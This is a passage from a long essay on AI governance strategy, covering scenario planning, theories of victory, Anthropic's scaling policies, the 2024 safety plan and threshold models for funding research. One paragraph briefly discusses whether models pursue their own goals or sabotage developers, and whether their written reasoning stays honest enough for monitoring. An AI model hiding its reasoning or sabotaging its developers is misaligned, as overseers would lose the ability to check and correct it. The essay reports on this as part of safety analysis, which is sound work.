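Estimates like these depend on things that nobody can predict well. Convergence Analysis points to a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic judged Metaculus more favourably on a different set of AI questions, but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than many others. On the yes-or-no questions in that set, the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.207, where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. In a later tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months and still did not converge. Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should use *scenario planning*, which means testing strategies across several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

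A scenario combines one value for each strategic parameter. Convergence Analysis gives a simple example with two parameters, the time until AGI and the difficulty of alignment. The first has three values, which the economist Anton Korinek used in 2023: about five years, about twenty, or "business as usual". The second has the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases that Anthropic has distinguished. This gives nine scenarios. The parameters need to be considered together because they interact. For example, an early arrival of AGI might be preferable if alignment were easy and AI very beneficial, even though more time seems better when considered on its own.

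Adding parameters soon produces too many scenarios to examine. For a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield chose parameters that combine in 486 ways, and they examined most of the parameters one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four. But those four scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts, which scenario planning was meant to avoid relying on. Convergence Analysis thinks people can reason directly about four to six parameters at most. A funder probably needs only two or three that could change the next grant.

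Suppose we add a scenario to the worked example in which the critical moment comes much sooner and the four chances fall to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The path's chance of success is then 1.2%. Ten more percentage points for inspections would add 0.6 points to that, and ten more for making the agreement last would add 0.3. The original numbers gave gains of 1.4 and 2.1. In the short scenario, improving inspections therefore adds twice as much as making the agreement last, but it becomes the higher priority overall only if that scenario is more than 70% likely. A scenario in which a path rarely works has little influence on how to spend money within that path, because the possible gains there are small.

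A different scenario may call for a different path. Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditionals that specify which endgame to pursue in each scenario, and by what means. Using them requires recognizing which scenario has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing observable triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either one would mean revising plans that assume a long wait for AGI.

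Governments already plan like this for other emergencies. The United States, for instance, used 15 national planning scenarios to work out which capabilities it needed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies the method to AI, using a range of scenarios to identify what a government must be able to do and looking for gaps. It finds that existing plans for AI emergencies tend to cover one class of danger in depth and ignore the rest. It also requires a pass on each rating instead of adding the ratings into one score. This seems sensible for a path, because an excellent treaty can't make up for having no inspectors.

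### Work that serves several paths

A funder who can't choose between paths may still be able to choose between projects. Convergence Analysis proposes asking whether a project supports several theories of victory, only one, or some at the expense of others. If no path is clearly best, it favours projects that help several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening the organisations that work on governance, because these keep more options open. If few such projects exist, it may be better to commit fully to one path or a small group of compatible ones.

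The test can be hard to apply because a project can appear to help every path when nobody has described its effects in enough detail. Raising public awareness might help a campaign for a treaty, but it would help the race instead if people mainly concluded that AI is powerful and China must not get it first. Two projects that each pass the test might also depend on the same scarce staff.

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, is a large version of the exercise. CFG began with more than forty possible interventions for Europe and five futures: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, America and China race, governments cooperate after an incident, or AI takes over its own development. Evaluators rated each intervention's urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures, and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty. It flagged an intervention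 as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides to it in particular futures.

One of the twenty is a single European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG considers it critical if a few companies dominate or the great powers race, and useful but less urgent if progress levels off. It also rates its political tractability as low and its difficulty as high. The list also includes foundational safety research and paying AI experts in government nearly as much as industry does.

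CFG's test helps find policies that Europe is unlikely to regret, but it does not show that they lead to existential security. CFG tested them against the goal of strengthening Europe's strategic position, and a bigger European AI industry could help some of the paths to security while making a halt harder. CFG also gave less priority to options that suit only one future, but a measure that prevents disaster in one future and does nothing in the other four could be worth more than one that helps slightly in all five.

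### The plan of 2024

One can try the check on a real plan using *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April. The series reconstructs the AI safety community's mid-2024 plan for success, as the author understood it. The author writes as one of the people behind the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to match their safeguards to their models' abilities.

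The first step of the plan was to gain time, mainly through conditional commitments. A company would promise to stop developing more powerful models if tests found dangerous abilities and its safeguards weren't ready. A less favoured alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead and use its lead to work on safety. Meanwhile, researchers would build AI that could double or triple their output but was still weak enough to control. Finally, they would use this extra labour to develop technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

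This depended on several assumptions. Nobody could halt AI development soon, but companies might accept conditions that would lead to a pause if the situation became truly dangerous. People couldn't solve alignment in time without AI's help. Makeshift methods would keep the AI helpers under control, even if those methods would fail on stronger systems. Researchers could describe the remaining problems clearly enough for AI to work on them, even if it did well only on tasks whose answers were easy to check.

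The plan led to a lot of work. People invested heavily in Anthropic as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to have a voice in decisions. They developed tests for dangerous abilities, which the commitments needed and which might also persuade politicians. They worked on methods for aligning and controlling existing models. They also explored more ambitious ideas, such as mechanistic interpretability (explaining what a model's internal parts do), hoping that AI could later do much of the work.

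By the author's account, the least effort went into working out how to turn AI labour into solutions, and many people hoped to "wing it". Matching work to conditions in 2024 would have exposed both that gap and the lack of an endgame. The plan, as the series sketches it, ends when superintelligence "goes well" and doesn't describe what would then prevent a less careful company from building an unsafe one.

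#### Did the commitments buy time?

The series says that voluntary commitments by individual companies now seem unlikely to hold, noting that other companies' policies were mostly weaker than Anthropic's and that Anthropic has since relaxed its own. The documents from 2026 largely support this but also show what the policies achieved. Anthropic (2026) published its assessment in February with version 3 of its policy. (The first version dates from September 2023, not 2024 as the series says.) Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better safeguards against AI help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, and add that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New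 York and the European Union.

The part meant to trigger wider action went badly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic adds that governments moved slowly and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

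Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still puts those recommendations in a separate chapter. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. They first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments.

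Better safeguards and new laws are real achievements, and they could count as progress on a path based on regulation. But the 2024 plan needed time, and it's hard to see how the policies provided much of it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) aptly describes such policies as good at controlling decisions inside one company but poor at adapting to what happens across the field.

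A careful reader could have foreseen part of the problem. Williams and Freund point out that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The plan therefore always required something closer to "Anthropic will pause, and its rivals will too", which deserved a much lower probability than "Anthropic will pause if necessary".

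#### The rest of the plan, and the bet on Anthropic

Other things went wrong as well. AI progressed fast enough that by April the author couldn't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. None of the ambitious research programmes had produced a major success. The American government was openly hostile to "AI safety", which damaged domestic regulation and the prospects for international cooperation.

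The makeshift alignment methods, however, worked on more capable models than some had expected. As of April, the author saw no sign of models consistently pursuing their own goals or deliberately sabotaging their developers. Models' written reasoning was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring, though the series warns that this may not last. Most government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived. The dangers had also become easier to explain because people could point to real cases, such as a model that Anthropic held back for fear that people would use it to attack software.

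The bet on Anthropic is harder to judge. In 2024 many people doubted that it could keep up with OpenAI, and it had much less computing power than its main rivals. By 2026 it was competitive anyway. The bet succeeded in that narrow sense, and plans that depended on a careful company being at the front looked more realistic.

The drawback was that safety work became concentrated in one company. The author estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill, and even says that the community has no independent existence outside it. Readers objected that many other organisations work on safety, and one thought the claim plausible for technical research but false for governance and policy. Even the milder version complicates the arithmetic, because if one company supplies the research, the voluntary commitments and the lead over competitors, a single mistake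 by its leaders can undo all three. Anyone estimating the later conditions also has to decide how far Anthropic's success so far is evidence of good judgement on the next question, and commercial success may be weak evidence. Moving the people and money elsewhere would have drawbacks too.

The plan may still have been reasonable. A plan with a 20% chance of success fails four times out of five, and the plan's supporters could not have known who would win the 2024 American election. The procedure can show that a plan neglected one of its own conditions, but the result alone isn't evidence that a better plan was available.

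#### Was it the whole field's plan?

One reader of the series called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and said it was not the plan of AI safety as a whole. The same reader said that much of the work of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, had gone into making sure people could pursue other plans too.

ControlAI, a campaign group, follows a different plan and asks politicians directly for binding regulation. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 of them supported its campaign. Some people had advised it to talk about current issues instead of extinction, warning of "downside risks". The lawmakers' support falls well short of legislation, but it is some evidence that politicians will listen to talk of extinction, and it suggests that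 supporters of the 2024 plan may have underestimated other paths without testing them.

### What did people in the field think?

The most direct attempt to find out was an earlier study, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, researchers at the think tank wrote to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 (47%) responded. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the project.

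Rethink Priorities asked each person for a theory of victory and for their view of funding each of 53 *intermediate goals*. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. An example from global health is "develop cheaper malaria vaccines". Rethink Priorities also asked for further goals, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and when AI would transform society.

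According to Convergence Analysis, the survey's report, by Räuker and Aird, sorts theories of victory into five kinds. International monitoring could prevent unsafe development, or America could prevent it using its own influence. The leading companies could coordinate, or one company could build an AI just safe and capable enough to end the period of danger. Finally, humanity could improve its institutions, try many things and muddle through.

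Rethink Priorities did not say in its public announcement how far the respondents agreed. It put the results in a shared folder, at first open only on request and later to anyone with the link, and set conditions on how readers may pass them on. This limits the survey's use for public argument. Average ratings of goals could also mislead. A proposal rated highly by supporters of a halt and poorly by supporters of an American project would get a middling average, although it may be essential to one of the paths. Because Rethink Priorities asked about both paths and goals, it could compare the ratings within each group, which would be much more informative than an overall average.

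The answers to the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also predate the release of ChatGPT. In a comment on the survey, a member of the team regretted this timing, because the release opened up new opportunities for policy and left the list of goals with some odd omissions. The team thought it might run another survey in a year or two. The closest newer work, by Delaney and colleagues, relies on their own judgement rather than a poll of the field.

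In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found broad agreement on a different question. They surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what companies developing AGI should do. The experts overwhelmingly supported measures such as assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. Someone who wants a worldwide halt and someone who wants America to win the race could both support these measures.

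## Can a field do without an explicit path?

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed on many measures without agreeing on where AI development should end up. There are several arguments that a whole field could work the same way, without anyone writing down a path.

### Is there anything to base a path on?

One objection is that nobody is in a position to have a theory of victory for AI. Military planners develop theirs by studying what failed in earlier wars, but nobody has ever tried to control a superintelligence. A reader who raised this with Katzke and Bullock also questioned their nuclear example, asking how America could have kept its monopoly on the bomb when Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped end it. They answered that the Soviet Union still needed a few years to build a weapon, that Russell wanted America to coerce other countries in the meantime, and that a country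 that developed powerful AI first might also use it to protect its secrets. They added that they weren't necessarily endorsing this.

Their answer deals with the spies but not with the missing record. The history of military strategy offers a better reply. When Gray complained in 1979 that America had no theory of victory for nuclear war, no two nuclear powers had ever fought one. Strategists had to reason from the parts of the problem they understood, and some parts of AI governance are understood too. Convergence Analysis points out that efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading have largely succeeded since the Cold War, except in North Korea, while disarmament has gone less well. It also explains why such successes may not carry over to AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned opinion against nuclear weapons without threatening humanity's survival, and climate change built up slowly enough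 for experts to reach a consensus.

The lack of a track record is a good reason to treat any path as tentative. But a funder who pays for alignment research without a stated path is also relying on untested assumptions, and others can't criticise those assumptions properly unless they know what they are.

### Can specialists leave the plan to others?

Another argument is that few people can take responsibility for the whole problem, and no central authority exists to divide up the tasks. Such an authority might even do harm, because a field that agreed on one exact definition of the problem could easily neglect a threat and later regret it. On this view, most people need a specialism more than a plan, and should produce building blocks, such as new information or trained staff, for others to combine later.

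This is sensible career advice, since a good machine-learning researcher probably shouldn't spend half of every week on grand strategy. But it is about how to organise a field, and someone could follow all of it without learning whether to support a halt or a slowdown. It also depends on somebody using the building blocks, which may not happen.

The greater danger is a gap that everyone thinks someone else has filled. Asking people to admit their blind spots would help a little, but organisations gain money and standing by appearing to have their area under control. Independent reviews and a public list of who is responsible for what would be more reliable. A field can have both without a central planner, but it can't draw up the list without at least a rough idea of what a good outcome requires.

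### Is it enough to reduce the risk a little?

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published in 2023, Holden Karnofsky argues for a playbook instead of a plan. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. He says people need a plan when doing nothing is sure to fail and success depends on getting several things right, as when starting a company. He thinks AI is different because humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing.

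He therefore looks for "plays" that help a little if they go fairly well, help a lot if they go very well, and remain useful even if people neglect the other plays. His four plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful AI company that keeps up with its rivals, and information security. For example, a handful of excellent security staff might make a powerful model difficult to steal, even for a government. If each attempt took months, the delay could matter a great deal.

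Karnofsky defended the same approach in a 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin. Open Philanthropy had found that campaigners for farm animals achieved more by asking companies to buy cage-free eggs than by trying to persuade people to become vegan. He suggested looking for similarly cheap measures that AI companies could adopt, with the aim of making the situation better, "not to make the situation good".

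The expected benefits of such work can look enormous. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that a field that really understood the problem might cut the risk from 10% to 5%. One extra person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 400,000 lives in expectation. But the calculation divides up a joint achievement as if each person's share had an effect by itself, which may not be true.

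Karnofsky argues that small improvements are worth having even if they don't make the world secure. He told Wiblin that he sees no way to get the risk truly low unless government policy plays an important role. But he puts the chance of a good outcome at roughly 50% even if humanity stays reckless, which leaves plenty of room for small improvements to change the outcome.

### Could society adapt instead?

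Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available. They therefore argue that society needs many defences, of which alignment is only one, and that the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species.

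Someone who takes this approach doesn't have to specify a final state or predict which danger will come first. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives examples in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026). Regularly sequencing the genetic material in wastewater could reveal a new virus early, and stockpiles of protective equipment would help keep essential workers safe. Both would be useful whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a misaligned AI.

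Convergence Analysis replies to people who see risk management as a never-ending task that if an existential risk stays above a negligible level, catastrophe is all but certain given enough time. This is true of a constant risk but not of one that keeps shrinking, as in Ord's example. A society that learned from each accident might keep reducing its risk in a similar way.

The disagreement is largely about whether anyone will still be able to learn from the accidents after they happen. Hiroshima and Nagasaki arguably led to better arms control, which has so far helped prevent an all-out nuclear war. Adaptation could work the same way if AI causes trouble in small, visible steps, but probably not if a system goes from useful to unstoppable in a few months. Kapoor and colleagues take rapid self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected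 the papers AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. If later agents pass such tests, resilience will look much weaker as a strategy unless something else provides more time.

### When small gains add up to nothing

Jay Bailey's 2026 post *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* explains why people in AI safety so often misunderstand each other. Some work is like building a wall, where each brick helps a little, and some is like building a bridge, which is useless until it is finished. Bailey has worked on standards for AI evaluations, which count as bricks because a mature field needs them, even if nobody can say exactly how they will save the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is trying to build a bridge. It asks for an international treaty because it thinks anything less would be insufficient.

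Marginal reasoning can go wrong when a plan works only if every part succeeds. Suppose a treaty would secure a good outcome, but only if inspections work, America and China sign, and everyone else joins. In this invented example, each condition independently has a 10% chance of being met if nobody works on it, and a $50 million programme would raise that to 50%.

| Programmes funded | Chance that the treaty succeeds | Gain from the latest programme |
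|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | |
| One | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Two | 2.5% | 2 points |
| Three | 12.5% | 10 points |

Suppose that $50 million spent on other safety work always adds one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome. A funder who compares the options one grant at a time will choose the other work every time, because the first treaty programme adds only 0.4 points. Three grants to other work will raise the chance by 3 points, while the three treaty programmes would have raised it by 12.4.

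A funder who compared the whole treaty package with three grants for other work would have chosen correctly. But making that comparison requires knowing that the three programmes belong together, which people learn by reasoning backward from the endgame. A small funder needs to know this too, because if others have already paid for the inspections and the diplomacy, the last programme is worth 25 times as much as the first one was.

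Most real problems are partly walls and partly bridges. A commenter on *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking* uses the Paris Agreement on climate change as a test case. Someone who designs one component of a device for analysing ice cores matters less to the agreement than the official who organises it. But without most of the jobs like the designer's, there might have been no agreement to organise. The commenter therefore suggests that a field should do as many of these jobs as it can, with some common-sense prioritisation. That seems reasonable for the groundwork, but the commenter also acknowledges that the agreement hasn't solved climate change.

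The value of adding to the same work can change as the work progresses. Slightly better tools for looking inside AI models might achieve almost nothing until the tools reach a certain quality, after which every further bit of work on them helps. Someone's overall pessimism about AI therefore doesn't settle how they should set priorities, because they also need to know the marginal value of more work. Marginal reasoning works well if the benefits build up smoothly from here, but badly if several things must be in place before anything improves.

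### Working at cross purposes

People who don't state their paths can also undo each other's work. In a LessWrong comment on *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, one reader argues that an AI leviathan is the only workable path to a future in which humanity expands beyond Earth. The reader thinks many steps towards defensive acceleration make a leviathan harder to achieve, and wants people to abandon those steps unless technology shifts strongly in favour of defence. Supporters of defensive acceleration can argue with this because the reader has said it openly. A funder who paid for both kinds of work without noticing the conflict might achieve little with either.

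The same comment shows that "moratorium" can mean either a permanent halt or a temporary one. If algorithms keep improving, a permanent halt would eventually have to cover home computers and phones, while a halt of ten or twenty years could probably work by controlling only data centres. Two campaigners could therefore work together for years before finding out that they want very different laws.

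Another complaint is that humanity isn't acting as if it means to solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that worlds which survive have a written, public plan, and that key people there look for the flaws in their own plans. Engineers on the Apollo programme did something like this when they worked out minute details and prepared for remote possibilities. AI safety looks much less like that. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time to reduce the risks, while more than 100,000 work to speed AI up.

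Karnofsky largely accepts the description. He told Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI probably deserves a score close to 0 out of 10, but he still thinks things could easily turn out well. Nobody has seen a world survive superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's account of one is guesswork, and he expects many of the worlds with plans to fail too. The comparison with Apollo suggests that a good outcome on the present course would depend heavily on luck. That is a reason to fund more planning, but the rest of the work may still be useful.

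### A portfolio of paths

A field can take paths seriously without settling on one. Todd prefers work that helps, or at least does no harm, according to many different views. His examples include protecting AI models from theft, testing what they can do, and planning how a slowdown would work before there is political support for one. He thinks even one extra year at the right time could greatly reduce the risk and would be much easier to agree on than an indefinite pause.

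Todd's list is a portfolio of projects. A portfolio of paths is more ambitious, with some people working wholeheartedly for a halt while others prepare for a slowdown or build defences. If governments refuse to sign a treaty, the other work is already under way. The field also learns from experience which paths are going well. CFG argues similarly for spreading policies across several futures, because focusing heavily on one could leave governments unprepared for the others.

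Whether one treats this as a portfolio or a set of conditional plans affects the budget, though Convergence Analysis says the difference is unimportant. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans that depend on how much political will there is. Strong international cooperation would allow ten years of careful work, and action by the American government would allow one to three. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, and with hardly any support, a small team inside a company would do what it could. A funder with conditional plans could wait to see which situation arises, but a ten-year agreement needs groundwork long before anyone knows whether it is possible. A funder with a portfolio pays for that groundwork now and accepts that much of it may be wasted.

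A portfolio also gives up scale. In the treaty example, $150 million pays for everything one treaty needs. Split across three paths of the same kind, it would pay for one programme on each, and each path would have a 0.5% chance of success. A portfolio also doesn't protect against a mistake all its paths share. If a halt and a slowdown both depend on finding the world's AI chips, a large hidden stock of chips could ruin both.

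People therefore have to describe the paths in a portfolio clearly enough to see where they overlap and where they conflict. Inspection technology is an easy choice, because a halt and a slowdown both need it. Helping a careful company stay in the lead is much harder to judge. It is one of Karnofsky's four plays and was part of the 2024 plan, but a supporter of a halt could reasonably see it as advancing the AI development they are trying to stop.

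## How should effort be aimed at a threshold of unknown size?

Many of the conditions on a path are all-or-nothing. For example, alignment researchers either find a working method before somebody builds a superintelligence, or they don't. A funder of that research would like to know how much work is enough and whether one more grant could make the difference. For most such problems, nobody knows the amount needed even to within a factor of ten.

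### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt, who studied these questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from a deliberately simple model. A problem has a difficulty, D, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. Less work than that doesn't solve it even partly. Let S be the total useful work everyone has finished by the critical moment. The path succeeds if S is at least D, so D is the path's threshold.

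If people know D, the value of extra work depends sharply on how much others will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 10,000 researcher-years and a funder pays for 100 more. If everyone else will have done 5,000 by the critical moment, the extra 100 achieve nothing. If everyone else will have done 9,950, the extra 100 are worth as much as the whole solution. If everyone else will have done more than 10,000, the extra 100 again achieve nothing.

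If people don't know D, the jumps disappear. Suppose D could lie anywhere between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that it is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 20,000 and 40,000. In other words, the logarithm of D is uniform over the range. If a is the bottom of the range, b is the top and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

chance of success = ln(S/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

A stock of 5,000 gives ln 5 ÷ ln 100, or 35%. A stock of 10,000 gives 50%, and each further doubling adds about 15 percentage points until the stock nears the top of the range. But each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so the value of a single researcher-year keeps falling:

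chance added by one more unit = 1 ÷ (S × ln(b/a))

This is proportional to 1/S. The table compares the two cases for a funder who adds 100 researcher-years:

| Stock without the funder | Chance of success if D is uncertain | Gain if D is uncertain | Gain if D is known to be 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35% | 0.43 points | 0 |
| 9,950 | 50% | 0.22 points | 100 points |
| 20,000 | 65% | 0.11 points | 0 |

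Someone who treats a best guess of D as a fact will therefore badly misjudge the value of their work. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worries most about people who overrate their work. They hear that the world is slightly off track to solve a problem and that one more push would be enough, and conclude that everything depends on that push. finm instead recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you probably won't make the difference but that a small chance of doing so can still justify the effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that people can also underrate their work. A funder in the first row who was sure that D was 10,000 would give up, although their work is worth more there than anywhere else in the table.

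Wider uncertainty makes extra effort less valuable in the middle of the range. If D could lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000,000, a stock of 10,000 would still give a 50% chance of reaching it, but doubling the stock would add only 7.5 percentage points.

The chance of success also changes as work proceeds. If researchers have put in 10,000 researcher-years and can see that they haven't succeeded, they can rule out the lower half of the original range, and the next doubling has a 30% chance of success instead of 15%. They can only make this update if they would recognise a solution, which is far from certain in alignment because a method could work on every system so far and fail on the first dangerous one.

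### Why use logarithms?

The logarithmic rule is mostly a way of handling ignorance. Cotton-Barratt intends it for problems where no range from X to 10X has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. His examples include fusion power and writing down a precise account of human values. Giving every child a laptop doesn't qualify, because people can estimate the cost. Someone that unsure probably spreads their probabilities quite smoothly over several factors of ten, and a flat line is a tolerable approximation to the middle of a smooth curve. The invented range above is too narrow for his test, since it puts a 50% chance on each factor of ten. When the 30% condition holds, doubling the effort should add no more than about 9 percentage points to the chance of success.

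Alignment seems to involve a threshold of unknown size. *How difficult is AI alignment* finds no consensus on whether current methods will accidentally produce AI systems that only appear aligned.

A different starting point leads to much the same rule. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem, except that people have already put S units of work into it without success, might model its difficulty with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. The chance that the next unit of work solves the problem is then a constant divided by S. This assumes a solution exists. If the chance of that is only 80%, all the chances of success shrink by a fifth.

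The logarithmic rule may also hold for whole fields, for a different reason. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of many separate problems, with difficulties spread evenly over several factors of ten and benefits unrelated to difficulty. About as many problems then take 100 to 1,000 researcher-years as take 1,000 to 10,000, so solving the second group yields about the same total benefit as solving the first but takes ten times as much work. The result is approximate. In one of his simulations, people work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of extra work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, but in the simulation it falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

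Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, notes that mathematicians had been proving a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially. This is a little evidence that each doubling of effort solves a similar share of the problems.

Kwa argues that a claim that one cause is hundreds of times more tractable than another needs special evidence. Suppose that doubling the effort on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, while one ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling. Few problems that people seriously consider are outside this range.

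### Where the rule breaks down

The rule stops applying once people know something about a problem's structure. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of COVID vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million plainly couldn't have supplied billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. A fixed cost like that sets a minimum for D. D can also have a maximum, if some slow and expensive method is sure to work, and then much of the probability is concentrated at that method's cost.

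Very neglected fields are another exception. A second commenter studied adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. The formula would make the first dollars there look extremely valuable, since 1/S is enormous when S is close to zero, but nobody could have spent them. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to errors in such rough estimates, also urges care with the idea that tractability hardly varies, and warns that people can be too optimistic about how much of a problem anyone can affect.

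*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. A computer-security expert in it thinks effort multiplies the *odds* of success, so some more hard work would not raise a badly run drone company's chance of building a secure product "from 0% to 10%". If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0% chance. The same sort of effort could be well worth making for a project that starts at 15%.

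The two models differ less than they seem to. The second, in which each doubling of work multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, is also a threshold model, but one in which D is most likely to lie near some central value. If doubling the work doubles the odds, it raises a 50% chance of success to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. A funder who thinks the field is near the middle of their range for D will therefore get a similar answer from either model. One who thinks the field is very far from the threshold should be much more reluctant to add to the same work under the second model, and more interested in a different path.

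Neither model accounts for partial success or for the possibility that extra work only produces a solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt thinks that more research usually does the latter, rather than solving a problem that would otherwise have stayed unsolved forever. The threshold model is right mainly when the solution is needed by a particular time, as it is here.

### Early AI or late AI?

Nobody knows when the critical moment will come, so S is uncertain as well as D. If AI arrives early, people will have had less time to work, and S will be small. The value of extra work is proportional to 1/S, so extra work is more valuable if AI arrives early. This is a reason to prepare for early arrival even if late arrival is more likely.

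Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tries to put numbers on this. He compares an early scenario, E, in which people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with a late one, L, in which it takes 20 to 70 years. The value of a little more work on either problem is the chance of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. In his first model, which counts only the direct effect of the work, this gives:

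value of early work ÷ value of late work = p(E)/p(L) × n(E)/n(L) × r(L)/r(E)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will be when the time comes. This relevance is higher for AI that arrives soon, because it is easier to see what will help. The term r is all the relevant work, past and future, that people will do on the problem before they need the answer. It appears as 1/r because extra work is worth less when there is already a lot of it.

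The second model assumes that work attracts more work. Effort on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline, so a funder who adds 1% to everything done so far leaves the total 1% higher ever after. Under the logarithmic rule, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. What matters then is how little people have done up to now, which Cotton-Barratt writes as h:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = p(E)/p(L) × h(L)/h(E)

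He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(E)/p(L) | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(E)/n(L) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(E) | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, h(L)/h(E) | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the late one. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two.

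These estimates are guesses by a few people who worked in the same building. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. In the second, the range is 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the result depends heavily on the logarithmic assumption. His firmest conclusion is that neither scenario is so much more valuable that people can ignore the other.

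#### How the comparison reads now

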